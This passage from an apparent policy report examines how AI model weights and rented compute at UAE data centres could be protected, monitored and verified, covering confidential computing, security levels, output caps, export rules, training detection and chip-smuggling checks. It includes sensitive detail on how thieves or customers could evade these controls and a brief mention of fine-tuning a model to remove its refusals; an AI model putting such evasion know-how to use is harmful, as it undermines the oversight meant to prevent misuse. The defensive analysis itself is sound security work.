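The protection has to cover every part that handles the weights. A large model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange data, so the links between them need encryption too. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover work shared between several of them, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300 chips intended for Stargate UAE, still relies on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor to isolate memory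 and check code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose the weights on the AI chip beside it.

Since 2025, academic researchers have found that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of current confidential-computing hardware. Thiergart and colleagues report that the makers consider physical attacks to be outside the threats these products are designed to resist. A company can accept that limit in Texas, where it hires the guards and can call the police if someone gets past them, but in Abu Dhabi both the guards and the police answer to the state, which might itself want access to the servers.

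### Seals, guards and staff

Better hardware could narrow this gap. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to have tamper protection wherever they hold unencrypted data, including the cores that do the calculations. Sensors would detect an attempt to open the chip, and the chip might respond by erasing its secrets.

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the AI chip, its memory and a second processor in an enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through the second processor. The weights could leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, and only other devices chosen in advance could decrypt them. Opening the enclosure would wipe the keys. The researchers expect this design to let developers run models in "less-trusted jurisdictions" without giving anyone there a usable copy.

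That would suit the Gulf well, but it is still a proposal, and its proponents admit that early versions may have to compromise on security. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues were still urging AI companies to press chip makers for stronger protection, because such features take years to develop. The chips now going to the UAE will probably never have it.

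For now, companies have to rely mostly on procedures. The SL5 draft calls for testing a sample of chips before accepting them, to confirm that the security features work, and for inspecting critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before use and periodically afterwards. RAND recommends regular sweeps for unauthorised devices. Seals on racks and logs of who opened them also help, but they mainly reveal tampering after it has happened. That is less useful for weights than for chips, because a company can recover a stolen chip, or at least count it as missing, but it can't undo the copying of a file and can only refuse to send the next model.

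Staff vetting has a similar limit. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five tiers, with more thorough checks for people closer to the weights. For the upper tiers, the company interviews the person and their references. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive area without an escort, and they must work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government security clearance. They doubt it is enough against the most capable states, and suggest that companies may need a government's help.

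That help would be awkward to arrange in the UAE, because the Emirati government has the best information about local staff but is also the government most able to pressure them. The United States can investigate its own citizens more easily, but Americans working in Abu Dhabi are subject to Emirati law.

OpenAI promises in its 2025 statement *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security* that no person or organisation will gain access to its systems, intellectual property or models "without our direct approval". This clearly covers anyone with a user account, but it is less clear whether it covers people who work beside the servers without one, such as cooling engineers.

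### RAND's security levels, and what companies claim

RAND's 2024 study also defined five security levels, which are now the usual way to describe how well a company protects its weights. Each level is meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the one before and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs, standard security products |
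| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restrictive software, sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
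| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

At the time, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and confidential computing promising but not ready for commercial use. The experts it consulted largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

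The levels describe how skilled and well funded an attacker is, and they largely assume that the attacker has to avoid being caught. The Emirati state might not have to, so a data centre that met SL4 in the United States could fall short of it in Abu Dhabi against that state, even with identical equipment and procedures. The same data centre might still be well defended against Russian or Chinese hackers working from abroad, provided they had no help from inside the country.

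In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It models the attacker as an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The contributors it thanks include OpenAI's chief information security officer and the deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, another AI developer. The group cautions that this doesn't mean they endorse the whole document. Members of the RAND team have separately proposed a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for IFP, an American think tank.

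The draft would keep the weights in isolated enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. It therefore can't apply to a site that answers questions from the public, which is the main advertised purpose of Stargate UAE. RAND faced the same problem in 2024, and it exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation and called for more research on how to protect them. So even if the host were fully trustworthy, a Gulf data centre serving ChatGPT could not meet SL5 as the task force now defines it.

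Training models in the Gulf would expose the techniques and design knowledge behind them, as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge. It is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so confidential computing can't protect it the way it protects a single file. A site that only runs finished models needs fewer researchers and less of their code, which gives the companies a security reason to keep their most advanced training at home.

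It is hard to tell what level any company meets today because, according to *Security*, AI developers do not publicly state theirs. OpenAI's statement on sites abroad doesn't name a level either. It promises "hardware-backed security", strong cryptography and protections that increase with the model's capability, but doesn't say whether the decryption keys stay in the United States or whether the weights run under confidential computing. An outsider couldn't tell from these promises whether a site meets SL2 or SL4.

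The Stargate UAE partners have said that Cisco will supply "zero-trust security", according to mohamedbinzayed.ae. In a zero-trust network, every user and device has to prove its identity for each request, even from inside the building. This protects well against stolen passwords and intruders who move from one machine to another, but it does little against someone who physically opens a server.

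The surest way to protect a model is not to deploy it there, so OpenAI's most useful promise may be to assess the risks of each new model before deploying it. The company says some advanced models may present risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments".

There is some evidence of which models OpenAI sends to the UAE. In August 2026 it began to let business and public-sector customers run ChatGPT on chips there, a service it offers in only two other regions, the United States and Europe. According to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, only GPT-5.2 was available at launch, and the newer GPT-5.6 family was excluded. The gap seems to have narrowed since. Of three undated copies of OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, one lists only GPT-5.2 for the UAE, another lists only GPT-5.5 and a model called GPT-5.6 Luna, and the third lists the GPT-5.6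 family. The order of these copies is a guess based on the model numbers.

OpenAI may have held back the newer models for security, but a shortage of suitable chips would explain the delay equally well, and tbreak doesn't give a reason. It also doesn't say which data centre runs the service. Epoch AI listed no working capacity at Stargate UAE in November, so the chips are probably elsewhere in the country. If so, OpenAI's weights are already in an Emirati building the public can't identify, under protections the company has described only in general terms.

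### Limiting what leaves the building

A company can also limit how much data leaves the site, which may protect the weights even after an attacker has got past the encryption. This is possible because a model is very large and its answers are small. RAND includes such limits at SL4 and wants hardware to enforce them, since an intruder who controlled the software could switch off a software limit.

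A model with 1.05 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A network link of 10 gigabits per second could send it out of the building in 14 minutes. If the hardware let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the building, stealing the model would take 105 days, and the company would have much longer to notice.

Capping outgoing data is difficult because the site also has to send answers to its users. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and take up about four bytes each. A site serving a million tokens a second would send about 346 gigabytes a day, so a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would block 97 percent of this traffic. If the cap were just high enough for all the answers, a thief who used the whole allowance could copy the model out in about three days.

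Such a thief would be easy to notice, because users would stop getting answers. A thief who took only 1 percent of the allowance would be much harder to detect but would need about ten months, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

Separate caps on small groups of machines would be more effective than one cap for the whole site. Suppose 100 servers share the work equally, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit of about 3.5 gigabytes a day. An attacker who controlled one server would need ten months to copy out the weights, even if he used its entire allowance. To do it in three days, he would have to control all 100 servers and combine what they sent. Someone who controlled the building might manage that even if a hacker could not.

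The operator can also reduce the legitimate traffic. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing this text before the answer leaves the protected area. Images increase the traffic, since a one-megabyte image uses as much of the allowance as 250,000 tokens. OpenAI's UAE service did not offer image generation at launch, though there is no sign that this was for security.

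RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both views are understandable, because a cap on output is most effective where a site's normal output is small compared with the model. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that it is small, and say that other controls are necessary where it isn't. A site that mostly does internal research can meet this assumption much more easily than one serving half the world's population.

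Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. The SL5 draft requires companies to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media, so guards would have to distinguish an approved drive from a stolen one. Reuters reports that the UAE will probably replace the single campus with a network of data centres to reduce vulnerability to Iranian missiles. More sites would mean more copies of the weights to protect, whereas RAND advises keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

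### A thief, an insider and a state

An ordinary thief would probably fail if the company used all these measures. A stolen drive would contain only encrypted weights, and a stolen server would lose its decrypted copy when unplugged and would then need a new key from the United States. A criminal hacker would have to get through the protected memory and then spend weeks or months sending out the file. Hackers working for a major state are more likely to know of an undisclosed software flaw that would get them into the protected memory, and the limits on outgoing data matter most against them.

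The risk from insiders depends on their job. Confidential computing protects reasonably well against an administrator in Abu Dhabi who has passwords but never touches the machines. It protects much less well against a technician who can spend time alone with a server, so the rule about working in pairs matters. The most dangerous insider may be an employee in the United States who can approve new software or release keys. That person could get around most of the protections without visiting the Gulf, so the SL5 draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models.

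A state with lawful entry is much harder to stop. It can send the guards home, compel the staff to help, bring in its own specialists and keep the equipment for as long as it likes. If the machines are switched off and the keys are in the United States, the state gets nothing it can read. But while a model is running, its weights are on hardware whose makers do not claim it will resist a physical attack. A determined state could probably copy them, although it might need months of preparation and might be caught. The company can reduce the potential loss by sending older models, such as GPT-5.2, which are less valuable than its newest.

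## Can an operator limit who uses the machines and what they train?

A customer that can rent enough chips does not need to steal a model's weights, because it can train or adapt its own model. The operator can turn such a customer away, restrict what it runs, or cut it off after noticing misuse. Since 19 November 2026, American law has also required a licence to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies over a network, wherever the data centre is.

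### Admitting a customer

The operator first establishes who the customer is. It asks for registration documents, the directors' names and a means of payment, and confirms that they all belong to the same company. It then traces ownership through any holding companies and funds to the ultimate parent, whose home country helps determine which American chip restrictions apply. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), advised exporters to trace the ultimate ownership of every customer, wherever it operates.

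The operator also compares the names with American sanctions lists and with the Entity List, BIS's list of companies that need a licence to receive certain goods. Egan and colleagues advise suppliers to keep running these checks on the approved recipients in the UAE. But a name check can miss an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to affiliates, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a further extension of the suspension among new regulations.

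Next, the customer declares how many chips it wants, what it will run on them and who else will have access. The fullest public example of what the US government can demand at this stage is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which sets conditions for selling the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to Chinese buyers. The exporter must describe how the buyer checks its customers and list the intended remote users from China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission to pass model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user.

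The approved recipients in the UAE, including G42, need no licence. Under the published rules, an exporter therefore has to tell BIS more about the remote users of an H200 in China than about the remote users of a newer chip that G42 buys.

Once the customer has access, the operator compares the customer's use with what was declared, and can suspend the account if the two don't match. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, regard suspension as the main advantage of renting over exporting. A government can't take back a chip it has allowed into China, but a cloud company can cut off a rented one at any time. Egan and Heim propose that the US government require cloud companies to keep records, look for fraud and report high-risk customers. But suspension comes too late if the customer has already trained a model and copied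 it elsewhere.

### Where the checks fail

A front company can have genuine papers and a local director while a Chinese company supplies the money and the instructions. The registered shareholder may be holding the shares for someone else, or a loan agreement may give control to an outsider who owns no shares. An operator can ask about such arrangements, but it can't search a customer's offices. If it isn't satisfied with the answers, it can only refuse the business.

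Some Chinese companies may not have needed to hide their identity. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that they had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, without the required licences.

Resellers make the real user harder to identify. G42's cloud business, Core42, might sell capacity to a cloud company that resells it to a software developer working for a client in Shenzhen. Each seller knows its own buyer, but Core42 may see only one account using a lot of chips. It could demand the reseller's customer list, but it would have to trust that the list was accurate. Prohibiting resale would be safer, but Core42 would lose a large part of the market.

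The Emirati government, an approved recipient, is harder to limit, though its identity isn't in doubt. A ministry may keep its purposes secret, and suspending its account would mean cutting off the state that provides the operator's electricity and police. The government also keeps company records that an operator needs to check other customers, and it could vouch for a company it wanted the operator to accept.

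An operator also cannot assume that the UAE shares Washington's view of which customers are suspicious. According to Just Security, the UAE offered no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia in return for the July rule. An American company that suspected an Emirati agency would probably do better to alert the US government than to investigate on its own.

### What the operator can see

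The operator can learn a lot without reading a customer's data. To bill a customer, it has to know how many chips the customer used and for how long. Egan and Heim point out that these chip-hours can be used to estimate the total number of calculations, so this monitoring needs no new intrusion into customers' privacy. The operator can also measure electricity use, network traffic and the amount of data stored.

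How much an operator can see depends on what it sells. A customer who only sends questions to OpenAI's models can't run a training program, and OpenAI's software handles every question. A customer who rents whole servers controls the software on them and can remove the operator's monitoring tools. The operator still has readings from the power supply and the network equipment, but these don't show what the calculations are for or who will receive the results.

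### Remote access before November 2026

For several years Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips, but apparently they could rent them. In October 2023 BIS announced a licence requirement for advanced chips exported to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. It didn't make clear whether chips in Malaysia were "for" a Chinese company that only rented them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres then multiplied in neighbouring countries to supply compute to China. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the seller didn't send the user any goods, software or technology, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

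In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, even though the agency was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance dealt with chips supplied to those companies and did not settle whether they could rent chips owned by others. It also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing chips they already had. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS had not defined the term, and that operators still had to consider their legal obligations when taking on new clients.

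Just Security's claim that limits on Chinese remote access to UAE sites existed only in export licences was largely right in July 2026, since the general rules on weapons and military intelligence didn't cover ordinary commercial rental. BIS now disputes this in part, maintaining that the 2023 requirement always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including cases where that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even on BIS's reading, a Chinese company could have rented half of a site's compute without a licence.

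### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS decides applications case by case.

The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre begins to serve such companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

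This control also applies to the UAE's approved recipients. BIS placed it in part 744 of the export regulations, which the July approvals do not override, and WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres run by American companies. G42, Microsoft and Oracle can therefore import chips into Abu Dhabi without a licence but need one to rent large numbers of them to a Chinese company. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the licence requirement for unlisted recipients in the UAE, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

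BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. According to a copy of the technical note published by Gomsa (2026), a customs broker, BIS takes the highest result if a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, and ignores the extra speed a chip gains by skipping zeros. A chip that performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers would score at least 40,000, so the limit is at most 300 such chips, or about four of Nvidia's 72-chip servers. The limit is about 750 of the older H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

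The 300-chip limit is less than 1 percent of the 35,000 chips approved for G42. An operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS counts data centres that share work as one. The UAE's reported plan for a network of smaller sites would make no difference if the sites worked together. How BIS will count customers is less clear. WilmerHale seems to apply the limit to the combined access of all the companies concerned, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company. On Katten's wording, several unrelated Chinese customers could each rent up to 300 chips.

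BIS also tries to stop buyers from using front companies and resellers to get around its rules. Suppliers must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies or individuals own or control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A licence may also be needed when a permitted customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The wording leaves unclear whether an Emirati developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download would be "providing" the model to Chinese companies.

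An exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. It excludes systems that generate new content, such as a shopping assistant that writes its own answers.

The legal basis of the rule is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law to control rentals. BIS has acted even though Congress hasn't passed the bill. If a court decided that existing law covers only the movement of goods, software and technology, BIS would need the bill. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

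In 2023, Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies because American cloud companies would lose customers and China would be encouraged to develop its own chips. The November rule partly accommodates these concerns by permitting small rentals and allowing BIS to license larger ones, but the rule does little to help an operator who can't tell which customers are Chinese.

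### Shares for American and local users

Governments can also limit use by reserving part of the capacity. For example, the UAE's reported annual quota of 500,000 chips sets aside a fifth for G42. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) describes the quota as a preliminary agreement.

Such a quota only determines who holds the chips, so an American cloud company could rent its entire share to foreign customers unless another rule stopped it. A quota based on share of users would be more meaningful, although someone would have to define how to measure that share. Nvidia reportedly told data centre operators in November 2026 that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. At a site with 35,000 chips, that could leave about 17,000 for Chinese customers, far more than BIS now allows without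 a licence.

Reserving a share of capacity for local users serves the opposite purpose, since the host wants to keep foreign customers from taking it all. An operator that promised 20 percent of a site's chip-hours could technically honour the promise by offering Emirati agencies the hours when few other customers want the machines. A fixed number of chips, available at all times, would be a better guarantee for the host, but some would sit idle when local demand was low.

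### Bans, ceilings and inference-only sites

Rules on who may use the machines don't determine what an approved customer may train. No published agreement for the Gulf sites appears to forbid training or cap its size, although secret licence conditions might.

A complete ban would forbid customers to change any model's weights. This would rule out much ordinary business, such as a hospital adapting a model to its own medical terms. It would also conflict with the ambitions of Gulf officials, who hoped for chips that would let companies like G42 and Humain train their own frontier models, according to Just Security, although Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications even before the war with Iran.

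A ceiling would permit training up to a certain number of operations. Egan and Heim favour using a threshold based on operations to decide which customers to watch, and want the government to revise it as training methods become more efficient. An operator could enforce a ceiling using its billing records. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, for example, a ceiling of 10^26 operations equals about 28 million chip-hours. A customer could try to evade the ceiling by dividing the work among several accounts or cloud companies, so the companies would need to compare their records.

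An inference-only site would run only finished models. The operator could let customers send requests but not run their own programs, and use attestation to confirm that the servers have loaded only approved inference software. It could also leave out the fast links between servers that large training runs need, which would make it very hard to train a frontier model from scratch. But one GB300 server connects 72 chips, which is enough to adapt a large model.

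If customers do run their own programs, the operator has to infer what they are doing from usage records:

| Record | Large training run | Inference for the public | What could mislead the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips working on one task | Thousands, in step | One server or a few per request | A customer splits a run among accounts |
| Load over time | Steady for weeks or months | Rises and falls with users' day | Inference jobs that can wait run all night |
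| Traffic between servers | Heavy and regular | Usually lighter | Some training methods exchange results less often |
| Traffic with the outside | Little once the data have arrived | Constant requests and answers | A customer generates false requests |
| Files saved | Repeated copies of the whole model | Mostly logs and conversations | Encryption hides what a file contains |

No single record is conclusive, but a customer training a frontier model would struggle to disguise all of them for months, since doing so would slow the run or cost more money. Records are less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. The model spends much of this time producing answers, so parts of the run look like inference. The records are also only as trustworthy as the operator that keeps them, unless someone else can check them.

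### How long a large training run takes

The time needed for a training run is

total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves, and it is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40 percent, each completes 10^15 useful operations a second. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any model's training was 5 × 10^26 operations, though newer models may have needed more.

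| Chips | What the number represents | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Approximate limit in the November rule | 53 years |
| 17,500 | 5 percent of a site with 350,000 chips | 330 days |
| 35,000 | G42's approval of November 2025 | 165 days |
| 100,000 | G42's reported yearly share | 58 days |
| 350,000 | Low estimate for a 1 GW site | 17 days |

The estimate assumes a chip speed suited to calculations with 16-bit numbers. Advertised speeds are often higher because they refer to shorter numbers or to calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. A developer who could train with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed would need only 83 days on 35,000 chips. Lower utilisation would lengthen the run, and 40 percent would be difficult to sustain across 350,000 chips working together.

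G42's first approval therefore covered enough chips to complete a run of this size in under six months, if the company had the skills and data and used every chip. A Chinese company that stays within the November limit cannot complete such a run.

In the 5 percent example, a customer would have to hide 17,500 chips running for 11 months. At about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, they would draw 33 megawatts, which an honest operator could hardly overlook. The customer would more likely rent the chips openly and lie about their purpose, or the operator would have to be part of the deception.

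### Adapting an existing model

Adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one from scratch because the weights already contain most of what the model has learned. Anyone can download the weights of an open model and continue training it on a much smaller set of examples, perhaps to make it better at writing malicious software or to remove its refusals.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token of text. Training a model with 1.05 trillion weights on a billion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the large run. Under the same speed assumptions, 300 chips would finish in about six hours, and a single 72-chip server in about a day. Methods that change only a small part of the model need even less memory and produce smaller files.

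A Chinese customer could therefore adapt a very large model without approaching BIS's limit. The operator would see one server busy for a day, with no heavy traffic to other servers and no unusual power use. A company processing a backlog of documents could look the same. To prevent the customer from adapting a model this way, the operator would have to stop it from running its own programs or inspect them before they started.

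## How could anyone check that the promises are kept?

An operator can control its customers closely without giving anyone else a way to confirm it. The US government, the AI companies and the host state each want evidence that another party is keeping its promises, and the evidence they need depends on the promise. A serial number can show that a chip is still in Abu Dhabi, but not who is using it. A customer list doesn't show what the customers are training, and even a complete record of training runs might contain no trace of a stolen model. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the chips are there, who is using them, what they are computing, and whether anyone has copied the weights.

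No method answers all four questions, and most of them work only if somebody at the site cooperates:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Who must agree | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and site visits | Which chips are present that day | Use, and later removal | Site owner and host state | Yes |
| Location check by signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance | Chips that are switched off, and the exact building | Operator and chip maker | Partly |
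| Power monitoring | How hard the site is working | Customer, purpose and small jobs | Operator or electricity utility | Yes |
| Usage and billing logs | Which accounts used which chips | Front companies and deleted entries | Operator | Yes |
| Attestation | A chip's identity and software | The purpose of the work | Operator and chip maker | Yes, with gaps |
| Hardware that enforces rules | Whether a job broke a set rule | Misuse that no rule covers | Chip maker, buyer and host state | No |
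| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Almost anything, but only by chance | Whatever nobody notices or reports | Nobody | Yes |

### Are the chips there?

An inventory begins with the records that server makers keep of the serial numbers they build and that exporters keep of their buyers. BIS can ask for these records, which exporters generally have to keep for five years. But chips become harder to trace with each resale. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains, so it may not know where a particular chip ended up. By December 2024, Nvidia had reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro, which make servers, to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune (2025).

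On a site visit, an inspector compares the serial numbers in the building with those on the list. BIS says in the Federal Register that it has an "Export Control Officer presence" in the UAE and works closely with the Emirati authorities to prevent diversion. BIS doesn't say how many data centres its officers visit, and the July rule doesn't oblige the approved recipients to let them in. American officials have no police powers in Abu Dhabi, so to visit a site they need the consent of its owner and, in practice, of the state.

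The United States often asks host governments to do part of this work. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there, according to another Fortune report (2025). This can work well if the host government wants to stop diversion, but American officials still depend on what the host chooses to tell them.

### How many chips must an inspector examine?

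An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. Suppose G42 has received all 35,000 of the chips in its November 2025 approval, and 1 percent of them, or 350, are missing. Each chip the inspector picks has a 99 percent chance of being there. If the inspector checks 300, the chance that all of them are there is about 0.99^300, or 5 percent, which leaves a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

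Smaller losses take much more work to find. If only 0.1 percent of the chips (35) are missing, the same check has a 26 percent chance of finding a gap. The inspector would have to examine about 3,000 chips to raise that chance to 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, the number to examine for a 95 percent chance is three divided by the missing fraction.

If the inspector examines 300 chips and finds none missing, they can reasonably conclude that fewer than about 350 are missing overall. But 350 chips is more than the November rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Even with 35 chips, about half a server, someone could adapt a very large open model in a couple of days. Whether a sample of 300 is enough therefore depends on the smallest loss the inspector wants to detect.

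The calculation also assumes that the inspector picks individual chips from all over the site. At 72 chips to a server, 35,000 chips fill about 486 servers. Each server is two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The inspector can count the servers directly and needs a sample only to find out whether someone has removed chips from inside them. Suppose someone has emptied five servers, and the inspector saves time by opening only four and checking for all 288 chips. The chance of finding a gap is then about 4 percent. A 95 percent chance would require checking 300 chips scattered across the site, which would mean opening more than 200 servers.

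The inspector, not the host, has to choose which chips to check, and the list of serial numbers should come from the manufacturer or exporter. A company with several sites could move chips between them ahead of the inspector, so teams should visit all the sites on the same day. Even then, they learn only what was there that day. Tom's Hardware describes cases in which smugglers removed chips from servers after an inspection. It also mentions an accusation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips elsewhere.

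Attestation would make a full count much easier, because checking all 35,000 chips would take little more effort than checking 300. The inspector could send each chip a new random number over the network, and the chip would return the number with its signature. However, a chip that is switched off or in a box can't respond, and the signature alone doesn't show where the chip is.

### Checking location from a distance

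The time that a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. The checker needs a trusted server near the site, which sends the random number and times the reply. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, and it has to travel there and back, so

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

If a chip's reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km of fibre away. A chip in Shanghai, about 6,500 km from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 65 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up much, because light in empty space is only about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre. Slow equipment and busy networks also add delay, which makes the estimate less precise but never makes a distant chip look close.

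This method is good at showing that a chip hasn't gone to China but poor at showing which building it is in. Dubai is only about 130 km from Abu Dhabi, so a chip that G42 had illegally transferred to an unlisted company in Dubai would probably still pass the test. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also move the chip to Shanghai and leave a small device in Abu Dhabi to answer for it. If a chip doesn't answer, the checker can't tell without a site visit whether it has been smuggled, broken or unplugged, so location checks reduce the number of visits but don't replace them.

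Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that the company had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Monitoring software is useful only on machines whose owners run it, and a smuggler would leave it off unless the chip could not work without it.

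Some members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export and exporters to tell BIS about chips that turn up in the wrong place. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reported in November 2026 that bipartisan export-control bills were on their way to becoming part of the year-end defence legislation, but didn't name them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren telling the December hearing that Huang had lobbied successfully against export-control provisions in the previous year's defence bill.

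### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has been through several of these checks, and there is still no public account of where all its chips are. It separated from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation that used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell generation, which requires an American licence for export to China. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Biden administration's new licence requirements for Southeast Asia were due to start.

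BIS visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024, where Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes. American officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection, according to Sky News Arabia's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. A year later, Senator Cotton's office cited the boxes and the company's near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore in a letter about Megaspeed.

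An inspector who finds chips still in their boxes can't easily tell whether anything is wrong. The chips are present, so the count is correct, and they may be boxed for an innocent reason, such as a delay in finishing the building. But they are also ready to be shipped, and they can't be checked by attestation while they are unpowered.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), summarising a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, reports that BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers made an on-site check in June and interviewed the company's chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. But Cryptopolitan reports that another batch of Blackwell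 chips arrived in November 2025, perhaps through a reseller or under an earlier order.

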